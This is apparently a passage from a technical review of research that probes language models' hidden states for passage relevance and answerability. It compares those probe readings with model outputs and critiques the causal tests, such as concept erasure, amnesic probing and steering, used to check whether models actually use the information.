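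Probes trained on human relevance grades separate relevant passages from near misses poorly, but Lu and colleagues' probes picked out one relevant document among 29 near misses, and did so almost perfectly when it came first or last. Their probes had far more training data than the 54 queries that Bernardelle and colleagues used, and only 11 positions to choose from. The probes may also have relied on differences in style or length between the relevant documents and the others, which have no link to the question. This can't happen with key-value pairs, because the strings are random and only the key in the question identifies the right pair.

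### What the averages imply about wrong answers

Lu and colleagues plotted accuracies averaged over all prompts, including those the models answered correctly. For wrong answers, they state that the key-value probe still found the right pair, but they give no separate accuracy.

For key-value pairs, the average is high enough to support that statement. Suppose the probe is right on a share p of the prompts and the model answers a share g of them correctly. Even if all the probe's mistakes fall on prompts the model got wrong, the probe is still right on at least

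1 − (1 − p) / (1 − g)

of the wrong answers. With invented values of p = 0.99 and g = 0.70, that is 97%. The guarantee is much weaker where the probe is less accurate, as with documents in the middle of the list. Researchers could settle the question by scoring the probe on wrong answers alone, as some have done in simpler tasks that require a model to link names with attributes.

The two accuracies also measure tasks of unequal difficulty. The probe chooses among 11 positions, while the model has to copy a string of 32 random digits and letters exactly. A model could find the right pair but make one mistake in copying it, and its answer would count as wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and citing from it are distinct abilities. Their result shows that the location could be read from the hidden states, but not that each wrong answer came from failing to use it.

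### Late location and low accuracy

The probes also showed at which layers the location becomes readable. With key-value pairs, accuracy rose layer by layer and became perfect at layer 13, and pairs in the middle of the list needed more layers than pairs near the start or end. With documents, accuracy also peaked later when the relevant document was in the middle. Accuracy for those documents then fell in later layers, so some of the location information had faded before the model answered.

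Lu and colleagues then ran prompts with 35, 40, 45 and 50 documents. For each position where the probe's accuracy exceeded 60%, they compared the layer where the probe peaked with the share of questions the model answered correctly. Positions with later peaks had lower answer accuracy (p < 0.00005). They conclude that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it locates the document in an earlier layer.

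However, this comparison has one data point per position, not per question. Documents in the middle of a long prompt are harder to locate and use, and both problems could have the same cause, such as weaker attention to the middle. The correlation does not show that locating a document late makes the model fail, or that, among questions with the document at the same position, those with unusually late peaks are more likely to get wrong answers.

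The researchers also tracked the answer itself through the layers with a technique called the "logit lens". It converts the hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies only after the last layer. In the 30-document prompts, the probability of the answer's first token rose only slightly up to layer 20, wherever the relevant document was, and then jumped if that document was at the end of the prompt. Probe accuracy for most positions had peaked around layer 18, so the document's location was generally readable shortly before the answer began to emerge.

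*Mixing Matters* (2026) extended this work to two families of models that differ in how they move information between tokens. Probes could decode the position of the evidence in both families, even where answer accuracy varied with position in different ways. These probes scored higher than controls trained on shuffled labels, which show how well a probe can do without real information about position. The researchers treat the failure to use available evidence as a hypothesis and do not claim to have found its mechanism.

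### Detecting that the answer is missing

Slobodkin and colleagues studied questions that the supplied text could not answer. They took these from three collections:

- SQuAD 2.0 has paragraphs from Wikipedia, along with questions that people wrote to look answerable from the paragraph when they are not.
- For NQ, the researchers paired each unanswerable question with the paragraph closest to it in meaning from the same article, leaving out the one that annotators had marked as containing the answer.
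- MuSiQue has questions that need facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable version, the closest available substitute replaces at least one of the necessary paragraphs.

The text given with an unanswerable question consists of near misses, or has one in place of a passage needed to answer it.

The models were Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). For each model and collection, the researchers trained a linear probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the model's reply.

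The researchers scored both the probe and the model's replies with F1, treating "unanswerable" as the class to detect:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the replies, P is the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and R is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The score counts only whether the model tried to answer, not whether its answer was correct. In the table, the plain prompt asked for an answer, and the prompt with a hint also told the model how to reply if there was none. The last column shows how accurate the answers to answerable questions were, based on the words they share with the correct answer.

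| Model | Collection | Abstention F1, plain prompt | Abstention F1, with hint | Probe F1, plain prompt | Answerable questions, plain → hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 94.3 → 92.3 |
| Flan-T5 | NQ | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 80.0 → 68.2 |
| Flan-T5 | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 78.4 → 72.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 94.7 → 93.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | NQ | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 71.2 → 67.0 |
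| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 70.1 → 63.6 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 93.2 → 84.9 |
| OPT-IML | NQ | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 78.9 → 63.0 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 67.9 → 63.3 |

With the plain prompt, the probe beat the model's own behaviour by a wide margin in all nine cases. The paper's baseline, a probe on the first layer, scored between 15 and 48. This baseline is weak, because labelling every question unanswerable would score 67 on SQuAD, 82 on NQ (where most test questions are unanswerable) and 57 on MuSiQue. The NQ scores in particular look more impressive than they are. If the Flan-UL2 probe was equally accurate on answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 of 87.3 means it was right about 83% of the time, which is still far better than guessing.

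This experiment gives firmer evidence about wrong answers than the document experiment of Lu and colleagues. An F1 of 13.8 means that Flan-UL2 abstained on at most 11% of the unanswerable NQ questions and gave an unsupported answer to the rest. The model must therefore have answered most of the unanswerable questions that the probe detected.

Slobodkin and colleagues also used PCA to plot the hidden states in three dimensions. The wrong answers, where a model had answered an unanswerable question, formed their own group between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones on which it had abstained.

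### Abstentions among the lower-ranked replies

When a language model generates a reply with beam search, it keeps the k most probable partial replies at each step and normally returns the most probable complete one. Slobodkin and colleagues searched the other beam search replies for one such as "unanswerable" or "I don't know" and, if they found one, used it in place of the top reply.

For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD with three candidates, this raised the abstention F1 from 50.1 to 65.4 without any hint in the prompt. Wider searches found more abstentions. Scores on answerable questions usually fell only slightly, though the drop reached 8.7 points for OPT-IML on MuSiQue with seven candidates.

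The model's output probabilities thus contained some of the information that a question was unanswerable, but choosing only the most probable reply discarded it. A written relevance grade can discard information in a similar way.

### The effect of permission to abstain

The hint was a single instruction, which for SQuAD and NQ was to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. With the hint, Flan-UL2's abstention F1 on NQ rose from 13.8 to 83.9, and the average gain over the nine cases was about 58 points.

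The hint hardly changed the probe's results. On NQ, the probe for Flan-UL2 scored 87.3 with the plain prompt and 87.9 with the hint. The information was available in both cases, but it affected the replies much more when the prompt gave the models a way to express it. With the hint, all three models did slightly better than the probe on SQuAD and came within four points of it on NQ. On MuSiQue, they still trailed it by 3 to 21 points.

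Accuracy on answerable questions fell in all nine cases, by 1.5 to 15.9 points and 6.7 on average, partly because the models now declined some questions they could have answered. The hint's wording also mattered. In a trial on 400 SQuAD questions, 85.0% of Flan-T5's replies were right when the hint suggested "unanswerable" and only 60.5% when it suggested "IDK".

The plain prompt told the models to answer without offering the option to abstain, so some of the original gap may exist because the models were following instructions. This matters for whether such answers count as dishonest. The experiment does not show how often a model that is allowed to abstain still answers against a clear internal signal, because the researchers did not score the probe separately on the remaining errors.

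More recent models also do better when told they can decline to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on a mixture of questions, including maths problems with missing quantities. A reply counted as correct if it answered an answerable question correctly or declined an unanswerable one. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised the share of correct replies from 32–43% to 58–66%.

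### Erasing the signal

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested causal use. They applied concept erasure, which changes hidden states as little as possible while making sure that no linear probe can recover a chosen property. In the simplest case, it removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

In the two-dimensional toy model of the Opera House question, this turns the hidden state (1.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 1.0). The probe can no longer distinguish the passages, but the difference between the scores of "Utzon" and "Bradfield" stays at 2.5 because the model does not use the probe's direction.

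The researchers erased the answerability signal from Flan-UL2's last layer as the model produced the first token of its reply to SQuAD questions. With the plain prompt and beam search over three candidates, the abstention F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. When they counted an abstention anywhere among the candidates, it fell from 65.4 to 32.7. The signal therefore contributed to the abstentions the model did produce, even though it was too weak to prevent most of the unsupported answers.

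Two details limit this conclusion. The erasure also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%, so it did some general damage, and the paper does not report the effect of erasing a random direction. The erasure was also in the last layer, which determines the next token, so it may have removed the model's tendency to write "unanswerable" without affecting any information in earlier layers that the answer is missing.

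### Linear directions for unanswerability

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, moved the test to the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They replaced the trained probe with a difference of means,

v = (average h for unanswerable questions) − (average h for answerable questions),

and computed one such direction for each layer and each of several tokens at the end of the prompt. To choose among them, they added each direction to the model's hidden states and kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first piece of the word "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they multiplied its hidden state by the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and compared the result with a threshold.

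On the collection that supplied the direction, this method did slightly worse than a trained probe. Its average F1 over both classes was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 86.5% and 87.8% for the probe. It transferred better to other collections, where the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the probe, except on MuSiQue, where probes from other collections did better. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples from the new collection brought the direction's F1 to within 2.6% of that of directions derived from that collection. As in relevance grading, it was mostly the threshold that failed to transfer.

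Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. Lavi and colleagues read 100 misclassified examples from SQuAD and NQ. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels. Most of the others had ambiguous wording or an answer that appeared in the passage without a clear link to the question.

They then steered the models by adding the direction to the hidden state with a strength α,

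h′ = h + α v / ‖v‖.

The prompt allowed abstention throughout. The table gives the share of questions on which the models abstained, averaged over the collections.

| Strength α | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly has a causal effect on abstention, but it is less clear that it represents the absence of an answer. With α at +2, the models abstained almost as often when the passage contained the answer as when it did not, as one would expect if the direction triggers the reply "unanswerable" regardless of the passage. The selection procedure favours such a direction because it rewards an increase in that reply. Even when pushed towards answering, the models still abstained far more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones (bottom row), which suggests that they also had other information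 about answerability.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, three models answered PopQA questions from parametric knowledge, without any passages. Steering towards "unknown" turned far more uncertain errors than confident errors into abstentions. It rarely turned errors into correct answers. Among the 33 to 71 errors per model where the model seemed able to give the right answer, 3% to 11% became correct, about as many as with a random direction.

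### Checks for shortcuts in the wording

A probe can detect unanswerable questions from their wording alone if answerable and unanswerable questions differ in style. Lavi and colleagues found that their directions carried over to SelfAware, a collection without passages in which unanswerable questions are subjective, philosophical or unsettled by science, with an F1 of 71% to 79% after they reset the threshold. But *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that most of the signal in SelfAware is available from the question text without a language model, so even a nearly perfect probe score there is weak evidence of an internal representation.

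RepLiQA, one of the four collections used to derive the directions, has the same weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted its labels from the questions alone with an AUROC of 0.982 in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random item of one class above a random item of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

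The results on SQuAD and MuSiQue hold up under this check. Zhang and colleagues' text classifiers were right only 51% to 54% of the time on a balanced set of SQuAD questions, while probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B reached 89% and 87%. Kamiński and colleagues built a version of MuSiQue in which every question appears once with sufficient passages and once without, and a word-based classifier did no better than chance on it. In six models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, probes trained on either SQuAD or this version of MuSiQue also worked on the other, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. This supports the 2023 finding that hidden states represent answerability in a way that is partly independent of the dataset.

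### How much of the signal is missing from the output?

Zhang and colleagues also compared a probe with the probability each model assigned to a prescribed abstention reply, a comparison missing from the research on relevance grading. They gave the models permission to abstain and recalibrated this probability with labelled examples. They scored both methods with the Brier loss, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). On balanced data, always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

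| Model | Output probability | Probe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

The gap in these SQuAD results is much smaller than the 2023 gap between probes and written replies. The recalibrated output probabilities carried most of the information about answerability that the probe could read. Combining them with the hidden states still worked better than using them alone, even when the output method had more labelled data and more detailed scores. So for these two models, much of the information that seems unexpressed was already in the output probabilities, although the reply did not always reflect it.

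Permission to abstain works less well when the text is harder to judge. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, ranging from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, five documents per question. The documents contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. The researchers replaced the names in the documents with made-up ones so the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. A probe on one layer identified which of the three cases applied in 69% to 91% of the test examples, depending on the model. Guessing would get 33%, and a classifier based on word counts got 36%.

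The four prompts told the models when to refuse and when to report a conflict, but on 10 of the 16 models no prompt scored above 36%. Small models tended to answer every question, while larger ones often refused too much. Across the four prompts, OLMo-3.1-32B correctly refused 97% of the questions without an answer but responded correctly to only 41% of those with one. Its probe scored 93% and 86% on the same two groups.

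Some of these low scores may come from how the researchers scored the replies. They looked for set phrases in replies of at most 64 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B scored at chance with every prompt, while the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 80%. The only reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, had up to 1,024 tokens, and its score with its best prompt matched its probe's at 82%.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible but wrong answer had replaced the right one, and found that prompting did not make them abstain reliably. This failure differs from answering a question that the passage leaves open, because the altered passage does appear to contain an answer. To detect the error, a model would need another source of information, such as parametric knowledge.

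### Which passage to use and whether to answer

The two lines of work study different gaps between what models represent and what they do. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model had to use the right passage from a prompt that contained the answer, while in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiments it had to abstain because the answer was missing.

The second gap is easier to narrow with an instruction, because the right output is the same for every unanswerable question and the prompt can supply it. The first gap has no single correct output to supply. In their document prompts, Lu and colleagues already told the models to use only the search results and warned that some "might be irrelevant", but this general warning did not identify which of the 30 documents to use, and the gap remained.

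Allowing a model to abstain can also hide its failure to use the right passage. Suppose the prompt contains the passages about the Sydney Opera House and the Harbour Bridge, and the model replies "unanswerable" when it would otherwise have answered "John Bradfield". The user no longer gets a false name, but the reply is still wrong, because the prompt contains the correct name, Jørn Utzon.

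## Does a successful probe show that the model knows?

A successful probe shows only that relevance can be decoded from a model's internal representations. Saying that the model "knows" which passage is relevant normally implies that it can use this information. "Know but don't tell" is therefore a stronger claim than the probe accuracies of Lu and colleagues support.

Treating probe accuracy as knowledge raises five main objections, most of which have a good reply in the case of relevance. The last is that a model may not use what a probe can read, and testing this requires experiments that change the hidden states.

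### The prompt already contains the information

Anyone who reads the question and the passages can work out which passage is relevant. If a hidden state preserved the whole prompt, a powerful classifier could do the same, even if the model had computed nothing about relevance. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

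The important question is therefore how easily a probe can read the property. Hewitt and Liang test this with a control task. In one of their experiments, a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they give every distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

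| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network does no better than the linear probe on real tags but memorises far more of the random ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

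Control tasks rely on the assumption that the hidden states give no help with random tags, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Its method, which probes a model with a prompt, reached 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A property that a probe learns quickly takes few bits, so this measure reflects both how easily the probe learns and how accurate it is.

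Memorisation is a minor worry for relevance probes, because the main studies tested their probes on new queries or documents, where memorised labels don't help.

A greater worry is that the probe, and not the model, compares the passage with the question. A linear probe is poorly suited to this. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, q for the question's topic and s for the passage's, each equal to 1 for buildings and −1 for birds. The passage is on topic when q and s are equal. A linear probe computes aq + bs + c. Its score averages c over the two matches, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two mismatches, so no choice of weights can score both matches above both mismatches. If a linear probe does separate them, the hidden state must already contain something like the product qs, which means the model has made the comparison.

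Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, however, and even random weights mix their inputs in so many ways that one mixture may happen to resemble the product. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights, as some have done in work on discarding irrelevant passages early. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence of something the model learned. Comparing layers is a partial substitute. Lu and colleagues' key-value probes had the same form at every layer but became perfect only at layer 13, so the probe alone cannot explain their success.

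A probe could also use a passage's position as a shortcut for predicting relevance, because retrievers usually list their best matches first. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right result when copied into another run, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between a state and its own outcome. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B. The same control would suit relevance probes trained on real search results. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by using every position equally often.

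### Topic and shared words

A probe may detect only that the passage and the question share a topic or words, not whether the passage answers the question. Using unrelated passages as the negative examples cannot rule this out, because a probe could succeed by detecting the large shift that Yeh and Li found with such passages.

Near misses are a better test because they keep the topic roughly constant, but they may still share fewer words with the question, as with the Harbour Bridge passage, which doesn't contain the words "Opera House". A stricter test keeps the passage and changes the question. The passage that names Jørn Utzon answers "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" but not "Who paid for the Sydney Opera House?", although both questions match its topic and share almost as many words with it.

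Research on answerability has come closest to this standard. Kamiński and colleagues' probes worked on matched questions where a word-based classifier failed, so the probes detected more than word choice.

Lu and colleagues' near-perfect result on key-value pairs does not answer this objection, because it shows that the hidden state encodes where a literal match occurred, not that the model represents whether a passage supports an answer.

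### Finding a passage and writing an answer

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a model's can mislead, because the probe only has to pick a position in a list, while the model has to write an answer. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions with 30 documents each. A probe finds the relevant document for 900 questions, and the model answers 727 correctly. The model must therefore have answered incorrectly on at least 173 questions where the probe succeeded, but it may have used the document's location in those cases and still failed to write the correct answer.

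But even if the model used every location the probe could read, it would still have to find the answer within the document, which it did 85% of the time, and word it in a form the scorer accepted, which it did 95% of the time. That would give 900 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 727 correct answers, so these two steps would account for the entire gap.

A fairer comparison also measures the model's accuracy when the prompt contains only the relevant document. In this example it would be 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%. If finding a document and reading it are independent, then

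expected accuracy = probe accuracy × accuracy with the relevant document alone.

Here that is 0.90 × 0.81, or about 73%. If the model answered only 60% correctly, the 13-point gap would be evidence that it did not use information the probe could read.

In Yeh and Li's tests, Llama4-17B scored 64.0% on hard Natural Questions items when given only the relevant passage and 47.7% when three near misses were added. The ratio is 0.75, so the model behaved roughly as if it picked out the relevant passage three times in four. A probe would show a real gap between what the model represents and what it acts on if it identified the right passage in 95% of the same prompts, but not if it did so in 75%.

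Guessing also needs a correction. If a probe has the information it needs for a share k of the questions and guesses among n passages on the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k) / n.

With three passages, an accuracy of 80% gives a k of 70%. The correction is smaller with Lu and colleagues' 11 positions, where an accuracy of 90% gives a k of 89%.

Accuracies for single positions can also mislead. The accuracy for the first position is how often the probe predicts "first" when the relevant document is first. A probe that predicts "first" whenever the hidden state is unclear will score well there and badly at other positions. Such a bias could partly explain why Lu and colleagues' document probes did best at the two ends of the list. But it cannot explain the whole result, because the probes beat the model's answers at every position.

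The simplest remedy is to give the probe and the model the same task by asking the model to write the number of the relevant document. Bernardelle and colleagues did something similar when they compared probes with the model's own relevance grades. For some models, the gap between the two disappeared.

### Labels and the choice of layer

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model usually gets a single instruction. The probe uses the labels to learn which direction in the hidden state to read, but they contain nothing about the test passages, so on new questions the information about which passage is relevant must still come from the hidden state. This objection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that relevance is decodable.

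This is a bigger problem for the claim that the output expresses less than the hidden state, because the output normally gets no such help. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave the output that help by recalibrating its probabilities, the probe kept only a small advantage.

Choosing the layer with the highest score can also inflate a probe's measured accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the probe on each has a true accuracy of 80%. With 40 test questions, each probe's measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the true value, or about 93%. With 1,000 test questions, the inflation falls to about 2.6 points. Probes on neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

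Bernardelle and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer on validation queries, separate from the training and test queries. Lu and colleagues report accuracy at the best layer, but they used so many prompts that chance alone is unlikely to explain a large gap. However, choosing a different best layer for each position would favour the probe in another way, because someone reading a new prompt's hidden states would not know the position in advance.

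The same precaution applies to experiments that alter hidden states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, chose the strength of an intervention on 125 examples and confirmed its effect on another 125.

Sometimes several layers tie for the highest probe accuracy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that probes for a bracket-counting task reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. In a small model with the Mamba architecture, which updates a running state instead of using attention, the best layer was the second-last in some training runs and the last in others. Removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. A researcher who intervened only at the best layer could therefore have concluded either that the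 model uses the direction or that it doesn't.

### How to test whether a model uses information

The most serious objection is that decodable information may have no effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from hidden states and measuring what the model could no longer do. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
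2. Remove the directions that the probe reads from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does about as well as always choosing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states through the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.

A drop in performance suggests that the model used the property, but removing many directions could hurt performance whatever they encode. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As a second check, they gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop.

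They applied the method to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The table shows four of the six properties. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always choosing commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
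|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell much better than chance whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's word prediction accuracy at all. When they hid the words from BERT, as in its training, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier part of the network. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal lowered prediction accuracy, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

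*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula that makes the smallest change needed to remove every linear trace of a property. When the label of each example is available, the formula is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]).

X is the hidden state, Z is the label and E[Z] is the label's average. Σ_XZ is the covariance between hidden state and label, Σ_ZZ is the variance of the label, and ⁺ marks a form of inverse. For a yes-or-no label, the formula shifts both groups to a common average. Suppose half the prompts contain a relevant passage and their hidden states average (1.5, 0.5), while the others average (0.5, 1.0). After erasure, both groups average (1.0, 0.75), so a linear probe has no difference in averages to use. The main version learns the change from labelled data and can apply it to new examples without labels.

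*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear erasure does not make the hidden state independent of the property. Nonlinear traces can remain, and a neural network may still recover the property from them. If a model still performs well after erasure, it may be using information in a form that the erasure didn't remove.

Many researchers take a shortcut and remove only the direction that the probe found. Jiang uses a hidden state that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), to show why this fails. If the probe reads the first copy, removing its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but the information is still there, and a new probe can read it from the second copy. The model's performance will collapse if later layers use the first copy, but not if they use the second.

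Jiang found this redundancy in every case tested. In one four-layer model, a new probe scored 0.988 after the removal, compared with 0.987 before. On two tasks that require tracking a state through a sequence, removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated removal eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions eliminated less than 4%.

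Information that looked unused was therefore essential in most of Jiang's models. The one clear exception was a training run of a Mamba model, in which removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance and did not harm the model. Jiang trained or fine-tuned these models, none larger than 410 million parameters, to output the property that the probes read, so they are more likely than a general language model to depend on that property.

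### Recent tests of use

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They used a probe for whether a statement is true and applied it to Gemma-2-9B, which had instructions to answer incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, gave them 16,384 features to examine:

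h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, so w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

Here f_i is the strength of feature i in the hidden state, d_i is its direction, and w holds the probe's weights. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, |w·d_i|, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer changed.

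| Removed from the hidden state | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

The first row shows that the probe's direction influences the model, so the model does not ignore this information. But the features that contributed most to the direction's geometry were not the ones that mattered most to the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the contrast was smaller: features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. The tests also cover only one layer of one model.

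A model can also depend on information in its attention while a probe reads less important information from its hidden states. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer models with one attention head per layer to complete sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open.

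Probes could recover nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. But blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Activation patching identified the same location, since restoring activations before the second layer's attention had almost no effect, while restoring them after it recovered every answer.

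However, other interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that depth and distance help determine where the model's attention goes. Jiang's models, which learned to output bracket depth, also depended on it. In Jiang's transformer, removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. So whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task. An experiment in which the model grades passages for relevance cannot show whether it uses relevance when it answers a question from those passages.

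*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when information becomes readable and when it starts to affect output in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. In the subtitle's claim that representations become readable "before" they become causal, "before" means earlier in training, not in an earlier layer.

At training step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could already identify the correct label with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The 12-billion-parameter model's own output scores were then close to chance, at 0.524, and rose to 0.909 by the end of training. Xun added each probe's direction to the hidden states and compared the effect with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was too small to distinguish from that of random directions. Four of the other five effects pushed the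 model away from the right answer, and the only helpful one had disappeared by the next stage.

These results show more convincingly that probes can read the information early in training than that steering starts to work later, because in most models steering never became effective. The largest effect was 0.016 on the scale of the model's answer scores, which is below the measurement noise of 0.029 and 0.033 for the two largest models. The probes that were near-perfect after less than 1% of training may have read simple cues in the prompts, and the comparison does not include untrained models. Steering by adding one direction also does not test whether the model uses another copy of the same information. A replication on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

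Other work on Pythia suggests a closer link between probe directions and the model's predictions. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly the model's error in predicting the next token responds to small changes along the directions that probes read. They studied 12 properties of words and sentences and subtracted the response for control tasks. From step 64 of training onwards, the difference was positive in 90% of measurements on the one-billion-parameter model. This sensitivity does not prove that the model relies on these properties, but it makes it less likely that probe directions generally have no effect on its predictions.

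### Tests on a retriever

Of these tests, the closest to passage relevance is in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders* (Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand, 2024), which studied the retriever TCT-ColBERT. This model turns the query and the passage into separate vectors and multiplies them together to score relevance. Wallat et al. trained probes for six properties and could read all six. They then erased each property from one layer at a time and measured how well the model still ranked passages.

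| Property | Effect of erasure on ranking |
|---|---|
| BM25, a standard score for keyword matches | Worse, mainly in layers 9 and 10 |
| Importance of each word to the query | Worse, mainly in layers 9 and 10 |
| Names of people, places and other entities | Worse in almost every layer |
| Type of question | Worse, mainly in layers 10 and 11 |
| Similarity of meaning | No substantial effect |
| Which expressions refer to the same thing | No substantial effect |

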